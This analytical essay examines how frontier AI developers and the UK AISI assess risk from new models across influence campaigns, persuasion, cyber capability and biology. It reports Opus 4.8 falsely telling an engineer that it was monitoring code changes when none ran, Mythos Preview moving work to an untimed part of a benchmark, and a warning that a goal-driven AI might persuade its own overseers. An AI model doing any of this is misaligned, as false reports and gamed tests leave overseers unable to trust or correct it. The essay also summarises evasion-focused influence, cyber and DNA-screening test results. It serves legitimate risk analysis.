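| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% (40) | 46.8% (33) |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% (42) | 42.1% (29) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% (29) | 34.0% (24) |

Opus 4.8 gained 16.2 percentage points on its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in the voter suppression scenario and 8.3 in the polarisation scenario, or 28% and 18% in relative terms. It also beat Mythos Preview by at least 13 points in both, although Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 the weaker model overall. Even Opus 4.7 beat Mythos Preview at polarisation. General ability is therefore a poor guide to influence capability, which weakens the argument that a model must be acceptable because a stronger one was.

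Nine simulations is a small sample, and Anthropic published only the averages, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the 13-point gap. If each model's scores typically varied by about 10 points between simulations, the difference between two models would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If they varied by 20 points, the uncertainty would be about 18 points, and chance could explain the gap. Opus 4.8 came out ahead in both test scenarios, which is some evidence that the gap is real.

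### What the campaign score means

Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's gain to how it responded to obstacles. The model was better at recovering from suspensions and avoiding detection, and it persisted longer, but the quality of its posts and its basic campaign management hardly changed. Anthropic judges that the model would still need substantial human direction for many steps.

If this account is right, Opus 4.8's lead should have been small at the lowest level of obstruction and much larger at the highest. Readers can't check this from the published averages, which combine all three levels.

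A model that writes mediocre propaganda may still be dangerous if it recovers quickly from account suspensions. Suspending accounts is one of the main ways a platform stops a campaign, so quick recovery can keep the same posts in front of people for longer. An operator who already has plenty of propaganda gains little from better writing but might gain a lot from keeping posts online, much as an attacker with a long list of software flaws gains most from a model that can exploit them.

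Still, the share of criteria a model meets doesn't directly measure its effect on votes or beliefs. A model could meet all 70 and change no votes because nobody believed the posts, and a clumsy campaign could do harm if one false rumour happened to spread. The average also weights every criterion equally. Opus 4.8 missed about 19 criteria in the voter suppression scenario, and if one of them was essential, the campaign would fail unless a person made up for it. Such a gap would stop a lone amateur more often than a government agency with staff.

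In July, Anthropic rebuilt the test because platform defences and real operators' methods had become more sophisticated. A model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could create accounts, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through. Difficulty now depended on the number of fake personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and published the median score, out of 32 points, for the hardest level.

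| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

These scores can't be compared with the percentages from May. Opus 4.8 did better at voter suppression than at polarisation in the old test, but the order reversed in the new one, so a model's apparent strengths depend on how the test is built. The four models are fairly close together. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 2.5 points in one scenario and 2 in the other, and Mythos 5 beat it in only one.

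Opus 5 earned 73% of the points in one scenario and 81% in the other, yet Anthropic concluded that it "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Evidently, scores this high don't show that a model can run such an operation, and Anthropic hasn't said what score would. Without that threshold, nobody can tell whether another two-point gain would be trivial or would mean that a model could run one.

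### Safeguards against influence campaigns

The ordinary versions of all these models refused both scenarios, and in May they did so essentially from the first turn. But both scenarios are blatant, and an operator who wanted help would more likely ask for innocent-looking pieces of a campaign. Many such requests really are innocent, since candidates, charities and advertisers all ask for persuasive writing. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* explains that its rules forbid deceptive political campaigns and fake content meant to influence political discourse, but a model asked for a single message often can't tell whether it will become part of a deceptive campaign.

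In the tests reported in the Opus 5 card, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer every time a user made a plainly harmful election request in a single message. Anthropic also had simulated users escalate gradually over a conversation, in twelve scenarios that included targeting voters by their psychology and packaging invented election claims to go viral. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Opus 4.8 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Opus 5 in 91%, so the simulated users got something they shouldn't have in roughly one conversation in ten.

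### Changing one person's mind

The largest experiments on one-to-one persuasion come from AISI and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

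An average effect of 10 points on this scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It doesn't show that 10% of people changed sides, or how anyone would vote.

According to the paper's summary, persuasiveness rose by as much as 51% from post-training (training done after a model has learned from a large body of text) and 27% from better prompts. These gains look smaller when measured in points.

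| Change | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 41% | 2.9 |
| The same for GPT-4.5 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 27% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of GPT-4o from August 2024 | 36% | 3.1 |
| Small Llama model with a program that picks its most persuasive reply | about 50% | about 3 |
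| Most persuasive combination tested, instead of the average one | 69% | 6.5 |

The model that was 50% more persuasive moved people about three points further on a 100-point scale. Someone who hears only the percentage may think that 50% more people changed their minds. A few points may still matter, since the average conversation moved people by only 9.4 points.

The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, roughly half of what GPT-4o gained from seven months of post-training changes. So persuasive ability, like skill at running campaigns, can jump without a comparable jump in a model's general ability, and someone watching only for bigger models would have missed GPT-4o's gain.

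The researchers also tested the fear that a model will use what it knows about each person to persuade them. Giving models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with claims that sounded factual, but these were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

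However, the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly, so a developer might be able to make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments mainly compared models with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used four more experiments, with 6,923 participants, to compare models with skilled people. In three of them, each participant discussed a UK policy by text with either a person or an AI model and wasn't told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 but not its successors, so these results don't show whether Opus 4.8 is more persuasive.

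The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. The top performers in the expert groups won up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points | AI's effect ÷ humans' effect |
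|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

How much more persuasive AI is than humans depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. AI was nearly three times as persuasive as ordinary people but only 1.4 times as persuasive as champion debaters who had spent eight hours studying the model that beat them. The lower ratio is more relevant to an experienced influence operation, which already employs good persuaders.

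Much of the AI's advantage came from how fast it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The AI's lead might therefore be much smaller than in the table on a platform where people exchange short messages.

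The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Opus 4.6 raised an extra 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the extra 6.6 pence raised by the canvassers. This is good evidence that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. But the participants were giving away part of a small sum they had just received, so we can't conclude that a model could triple donations of £100, or persuade three times as many people to hand over their savings.

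### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a September 2026 follow-up, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. But the ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect had risen from 1.8 to nearly 5, because the human effect had almost vanished. Someone could use the same data to claim that AI's advantage had nearly tripled or that it had mostly gone. The ratio means little here because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

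The effect on donations didn't last either. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

How much this fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. Someone who wants to change a country's attitude to immigration needs effects that last or can be renewed, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI accumulate. A campaign in the final week of an election needs its effects to last only until people vote, and a scammer only until the payment clears.

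### How a small effect can do a lot of harm

Suppose a campaign texts 500,000 voters, 1% of them stay for a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot, and 5% of those switch their vote from one candidate to the other. Those 250 switches move the margin between the candidates by 500 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would move it by 1,000, while getting 10% of voters to stay with the original chatbot would move it by 5,000. Any of these shifts could change the result of an election decided by 400 votes, but not one decided by 50,000.

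Reach usually varies far more than persuasiveness. A post may have ten readers or ten million, but the AI's immediate effect was less than three times that of ordinary people. Staying on a platform increases reach, which is a reason to take Opus 4.8's result in the campaign test seriously even though its posts were no better than before.

AI also makes conversation much cheaper. A million ten-minute conversations would keep about 90 people busy full time for a year, while a model can hold many at once. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI would have this advantage because it doesn't tire and often costs less than a person, and that it would also benefit from drafting many replies and sending the best one. In the 2025 experiments, this method added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights, but only about 0.6 for models from the leading companies.

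The method brought a small Llama model roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting the most capable models therefore wouldn't keep persuasive AI away from everyone. In the experiment, though, a version of GPT-4o chose the replies.

Targeting may matter more than the small effect of personalisation suggests. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point, but a campaign can also choose whom to contact. Ten thousand conversations spread over a country will rarely change an election, but the same number in one closely fought district might. Choosing whom to contact takes good data and doesn't require a more persuasive model.

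Some harms require persuading only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with its own goals could try to persuade the people responsible for checking it. One successful conversation might then be enough, so the average effect on a large group of strangers would be a poor guide to the danger.

### What limits the harm

The biggest obstacle is probably getting people's attention. Participants in the 2026 experiments received about £12 an hour, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people will spend that long discussing policy with an unknown account without being paid. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, so a change in how its model argues could reach more people than any network of fake accounts.

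Distrust of AI may protect people from persuasion less than one would hope. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

Opponents couldn't reply in these experiments, but they can in an election. If both sides use equally persuasive models, their efforts may largely cancel out, so a better model that both can buy may change little. The danger is greater when only one side has the model, or when the company that makes it decides which positions it will argue for. Scam victims usually hear only one side, so counter-messages don't help them.

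These limits make a gain of a few points in persuasiveness unlikely to cause a disaster by itself, but they protect less against an operator who already has a large audience and a deadline.

### Google's and OpenAI's thresholds

Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation requires, among other things, a systematic and substantial effect on people in high-stakes settings. The 2026 experiments are some evidence of a systematic effect, since AI beat the human persuaders on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants. The effect is less clearly substantial, because it falls from 12.9 points to 1.9, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is not a high-stakes decision. So a model could beat champion debaters without clearly reaching Google's threshold.

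A tester could also express manipulation as an odds ratio, but like any ratio, it wouldn't show the starting rate. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The odds ratios are between about 1.8 and 2.9, but the percentages are easier to understand and show what share of people changed their minds.

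OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, but removed it in the April 2025 version. It said the framework covers risks of severe harm that meet certain criteria, and that persuasion didn't meet them. One criterion is that the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other measures, including its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

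The follow-up results give this decision some support, because opinions that drift back within months don't look like irreversible damage. But a country can't easily rerun an election after voters' opinions drift back. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers only mass casualties and enormous economic damage, would also exclude most stolen elections, however long the effects lasted. Because persuasion is no longer a tracked category, no gain on a persuasion test, however large, triggers stronger protections under the framework. Investigations of misuse can still catch an influence campaign, but only after it has started.

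## What does the size of a jump reveal that the level does not?

Comparing test results over time can give earlier warning than investigating misuse. A single result shows how far a model is from a dangerous level, while a series shows how quickly models are getting closer, and so roughly how long people have to prepare. A jump that surprises forecasters is also a reason to distrust their next forecast, even if the new model is harmless.

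### How soon could models cross a threshold?

Suppose a model can complete attacks that would take a skilled person 2 hours, and its developer considers 8-hour attacks dangerous. Models need two more doublings to reach that threshold, which would take 16 months if ability doubles every 8 months, but only 8 months if it doubles every 4. In general, the time left is D × log₂(T/L), where D is the doubling time, T is the threshold and L is the current level.

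| Current level | Time left, doubling every 8 months | Time left, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 8 months | 4 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 8 months |
| An eighth | 24 months | 12 months |
| A sixteenth | 32 months | 16 months |

A model at a sixteenth of the threshold can therefore be as urgent as one at a quarter, if its successors improve twice as fast. A developer can also lose more time by misjudging the rate than by misjudging the level. If it correctly expects a doubling every 8 months but has set the threshold twice as high as it should be, models become dangerous 8 months earlier than it expects, wherever they start. If the true doubling time is 4 months, the developer has only half the time it expected, so for a model at a sixteenth of the threshold it loses 16 months.

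The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, compares this to expecting a baby who doubled in weight in four months to keep doubling until college. He thinks AI progress may run into shortages of energy and chips, or into problems that current methods can't solve. This objection is strong against a forecast that needs ten more doublings but weaker when the threshold is two doublings away, although a trend can break at any time, and can speed up as well as slow down.

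### How fast is cyber capability growing?

AISI has estimated doubling times for the length of hacking task that AI models can complete. It gives models self-contained tasks and works out how long a human expert would need for each. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

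In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, a figure also given in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A model at a quarter of a threshold is two doublings away from it, so that revision alone cuts the time left from 16 months to about 9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

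Other estimates are in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

The level is harder to agree on. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives the example of models that complete six-minute attack tasks half the time, with that task length doubling every five months. Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, at about three hours for the same success rate. Going from six minutes to three hours would take about two years at Peters's rate, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in tasks and token budgets. Peters offers the trend, not as a verdict on risk, but so that policymakers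 can ask what would have to happen before models could sustain an attack lasting an hour or a day.

AISI cautions that its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the measured skills would work against defended systems. Someone still has to set the threshold by deciding how many hours of expert work a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous.

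### When forecasts fail

AISI's later evidence comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says it has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt it finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera a la prueba de ciberataque más difícil* dates to July, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so OpenAI's models went from never solving the network to solving it in every finished attempt in about two months.

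The prediction was one of several that proved too low. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, and progress still exceeded them. Forecasters who were merely imprecise would sometimes guess too high. If they keep guessing too low, their next forecast is probably too low as well, and a government should plan for less time than the forecast suggests.

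There are good reasons to be careful about what level the two models reached. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and that no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

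These caveats matter less for the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network with the same faulty router, the fault can't explain why it failed where its successors succeeded. A flaw that makes a test easier for every model makes them all look more capable than they are, but the gap between them may still be real.

### How long do defenders have?

A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't stop someone else from publishing the weights of a similar one. After a large jump at a leading company, people who defend networks therefore have limited time to prepare before attackers can freely get a similar model. AISI has measured this delay. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model for cyber attack when AISI tested it. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on simulated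 networks, which puts it 4 to 7 months behind. In earlier tests the gap was 6 to 10 months.

If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models will be able to solve something like Zero Energy between January and April 2027. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects this some time in 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. An organisation that looked only at what attackers can download today would see no reason to act this quickly.

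### Safety margins

A developer tests its models at intervals, so one could cross a threshold between two tests. Suppose the tests are 6 months apart and ability doubles every 4 months, which means it grows about 2.8-fold between tests. If a model is at 40% of the threshold at one test, its successor would be at 113% by the next. With a doubling time of 8 months, the successor would be at only 67%.

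A developer needs to know the growth rate to set a warning level, like Google's alert thresholds, because the level has to leave room for growth between tests and while the developer responds. If the tests are 6 months apart and new protections take another 3 months to build, the margin has to cover 9 months of growth. The warning level can then be no higher than about 21% of the threshold at the faster rate, or 46% at the slower one.

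A developer can also schedule its tests by progress instead of by date. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for efficiency). It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements made after training. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

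The sixfold warning margin had to be larger than the fourfold growth in effective compute allowed between tests. If a model is slightly more than a factor of six below the dangerous level, the tests give no warning. By the next test, effective compute has grown at most fourfold, so the new model is at no more than about two-thirds of the dangerous level. The tests now give a warning, and Anthropic still has a margin of 1.5 in which to act. If the company had waited for an eightfold increase, the model could have passed the dangerous level without any warning.

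A margin measured in compute works only if ability rises steadily with compute, which it often doesn't. GPT-4o became about a third more persuasive through changes made after its main training, and AISI saw stronger cyber results from a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold rule but also required a full assessment once six months of such improvements had accumulated.

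### What counts as "significantly more capable"?

Anthropic's present rule requires a published analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but it sets no numerical threshold. In April, Anthropic applied an earlier wording of the rule to Mythos Preview and found it significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest Risk Report, so it had to publish an analysis. Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview, so the rule did not require an analysis of Opus 4.8, but the company published one anyway.

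Neither model's card defines "significantly". Anthropic says its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and its Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model affects the latest Risk Report. Presumably the officer, who works for the company that wants to release the model, also decides whether a gain is significant.

This hardly matters when the gain is as large as Mythos Preview's. It matters more when the gain is smaller or limited to a single ability. Opus 4.8, for example, was weaker than Mythos Preview overall but better at running simulated influence campaigns. If "more capable" refers to overall ability, a model could improve greatly at one task without triggering the rule.

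Anthropic's employees could tell when the company had broken the fourfold rule. But the rule relied on a proxy, effective compute, and outsiders couldn't check compliance because Anthropic didn't publish that figure for its models. The present rule refers to capability, which is closer to what matters, but two honest people could apply it to the same model and disagree. Anthropic could reduce the disagreement by stating in advance how large a gain would count for each kind of risk.

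### Comparing a jump with a trend

Anthropic combines many tests into one score to measure how large jumps usually are, so that it can tell whether a new one is unusually large. The score, called the AECI, is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory assumes that a model's expected score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − B))), where C is the model's ability, B is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

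Fitting all of these numbers at once puts every model and every test on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests. Anthropic used about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. AECI scores therefore can't be compared with scores on the public index.

Anthropic then plots the scores against time and looks for a bend. It keeps only the models that set a new company record and fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The *slope ratio* is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before.

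The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depends on the date chosen for the break in the trend line. Suppose a company's record is 100 points at the start, 110 after 12 months, 115 after 18 months and 121 after 21 months. If the line breaks at 18 months, the earlier slope is 10 points a year and the later one is 24, for a ratio of 2.4. If it breaks at 12 months, the later slope is about 15 points a year and the ratio is 1.5. Anthropic tried three dates for Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

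Anthropic's largest worry was the choice of tests, since a different reasonable selection could have given Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. The scale is also a problem. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions. A slope ratio counts a point near the top of the scale as the same amount of progress as a point lower down. If the amounts differ, a bend in the line could come from the scale instead of the models.

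For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 tests instead of the usual 25. On those 11, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Opus 4.8 had closed a third of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. With so few tests, though, replacing one or two might considerably change the 1.4-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Adding Opus 4.8 did not change the slope ratios, because the lines run only through record-setting models and Opus 4.8 was below the record. The unchanged ratios are therefore no evidence that its gain over Opus 4.7 was ordinary. Opus 4.8 did set a record among the models that Anthropic sold to everyone, and a line through those models would have included it. That line would be a better measure of how fast the abilities of ordinary customers are growing.

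### What caused the bend?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled, and most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 is above 2. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because the slope doesn't show why progress sped up.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they attributed those gains to human research. It adds that the slope reflects the work of earlier models, since Mythos Preview can't have helped to build itself. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic calculates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, partly because new ideas need computing power to test. If progress is a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by about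 30%.

This argument is reasonable, but readers have to take its central part on trust. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to make public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Was Mythos Preview a step change?

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a "step-change" in cyber capability. Marcus, writing in May 2026, thought the model was very good at coding but close to the trend. He relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Responding to alarm about METR's estimate that Mythos Preview could complete 16-hour software tasks half the time, he objected that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software.

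Both descriptions can be right, because a broad index dilutes a gain in one field. Suppose an index averages ten fields, and a typical new model gains 2 points in each. A model that gains 12 points in cyber and 2 in each of the others raises the average by 3 points. That is one and a half times the usual overall gain, although the model's cyber gain is six times the usual.

The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. AISI calculated that the doubling time for METR's software tasks, at an 80% success rate, was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it, so the model was close to the trend in software. It was far above the trend in AISI's cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's index of cyber tests likewise put it about 7 months ahead.

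Marcus's point about reliability is weaker for these cyber tests. AISI also used the 80% standard, and Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks, each eight hours or more, in every attempt. His claim about general ability is harder to settle. Mythos Preview was above the trend on Anthropic's index even for general ability, but the index has wide error bars and relies mostly on internal tests.

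In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) used the phrase "step change" again, this time for the Zero Energy result. Two step changes in eight months may just be part of a faster trend. For someone planning defences, whether another jump is likely matters more than whether either of these was truly a step change.

### When a jump is too large to measure

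The AISI tasks showed that there was a jump but not how big it was. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and a model that completes the longest tasks every time might be able to handle tasks twice as long or twenty times as long. AISI gave each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable with earlier ones. This limit understates what the models can do, but without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

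Most of the tests in Anthropic's index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the error bars are widest for the strongest models, whose jumps people most want to measure.

One solution is a test with no maximum score. For example, Anthropic asks models to speed up a program that trains a language model. Opus 4.5 made it about 17 times as fast, Opus 4.6 34 times and Mythos Preview 52 times. All three far exceeded the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 4 to 8 hours of human work, so the test was no longer useful as a threshold, but it could still rank the models. Open-ended tests have their own problems, though. Anthropic had to discard some attempts in which Mythos Preview moved the work to an untimed part of the program.

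Models that always succeed can also differ in time and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy whenever they finished an attempt. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker using the newer model would finish nearly three times as fast at about 40% of the cost, an improvement the success rate doesn't show.

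Otherwise, testers have to build a harder test, which takes time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a test that takes five months to build will be used on models about twice as capable as the ones its designers knew when they started. Longer tasks also take longer to prepare, because testers have to pay experts to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes a person.

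## Does a stronger model already judged acceptable limit the risk of a weaker one?

Tests that need human experts are slow and expensive, so developers would rather not repeat them for every model. If a company has studied one model thoroughly and judged its risk acceptable, it can argue that a weaker model poses no more risk and so must be acceptable too. This is the *bounding argument*. Anthropic relied on it for several conclusions about Opus 4.8. On automated AI research, for example, it concluded that its analysis of Mythos Preview "bounds the case for Claude Opus 4.8".

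### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The stronger model's risk was acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable in any way that matters.
3. The new model is no worse behaved.
4. The new model is no more exposed to misuse.

If all four are true, the new model's risk is acceptable. We can write a model's risk as R(c, b, x), where c is its capability, b is its tendency to misbehave and x is its exposure to misuse. If R never falls when one of these rises, and none of them is higher for the new model than for the stronger one, then the new model's risk can't be higher either.

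But if even one of them is higher for the weaker model, that model may be riskier than the stronger one. Suppose two criminals get hold of a restricted model and each has a 50% chance of carrying out an attack with it. The expected number of attacks is 1. The company then sells a weaker model to the public, and 200 criminals use it with a 5% chance each. The expected number of attacks is now 10, even though each criminal is only a tenth as likely to carry one out.

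The assumption that risk never falls as capability rises is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but less so for accidents, because a less capable model may make more mistakes. Anthropic's staff collected examples of such mistakes from about 5,600 sessions with Opus 4.8. In one session, the model repeatedly told an engineer that it was watching proposed code changes for failures when no monitoring was running. A false report like that could cause real damage if someone relied on it for an important system.

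### What Anthropic skipped for Opus 4.8

To assess the risk from novel biological weapons, Anthropic relied on the expert red teaming and uplift trials it had done with Mythos Preview, and added only automated tests of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's reasoning about chemical weapons was more indirect. Chemists who tested Mythos Preview found that it saved time by summarising the literature but sometimes made errors that would have caused an attempt to fail. No chemists tested Opus 4.8 for weapons risk. Anthropic assumed that the findings about Mythos Preview would also apply to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was no better overall on the automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry. The biology tests are weak evidence here, since a model could improve at chemistry without improving at biology.

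Anthropic used the argument for only some risks, and it usually added some direct evidence about Opus 4.8. In the table, "misaligned actions" are harmful things a model might do without anyone asking it to.

| Risk from Opus 4.8 | Main support for Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards, since the model may give significant help |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The full assessment of Mythos Preview, plus automated tests of Opus 4.8 |
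| Automated AI research | The assessment of Mythos Preview, plus Opus 4.8's mistakes in everyday work |
| Misaligned actions within Anthropic | The assessment of Mythos Preview, plus tests of Opus 4.8's behaviour |
| Misaligned actions at other AI developers and in governments | The limited gain over Opus 4.7, plus limits on how these organisations use the model |

### Was Opus 4.8 weaker in every way that matters?

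Mythos Preview was probably better at biology than Opus 4.8. On nine general life sciences tests, Opus 4.8 won one, tied one and lost seven. If the two models were equally good and the tests independent, Opus 4.8 would have only about a 3.5% chance of winning at most one of the eight tests that weren't tied. But a lower average doesn't establish that Opus 4.8 poses no more risk than Mythos Preview, because a model can be worse overall and still be better at the one skill an attacker lacks.

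The automated tests of biological risk show the same pattern, with two exceptions.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, whole process | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2, whole process | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA designs that evade screening, pathogens out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
| RNA, score of the best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA, prediction for all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
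| RNA, prediction for the top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Virus shells, prediction by reasoning alone | 0.798 | 0.837 |

One exception is the screening test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a pathogenic virus but still pass the checks for dangerous sequences run by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes this was mainly because the automatic grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview had chosen.

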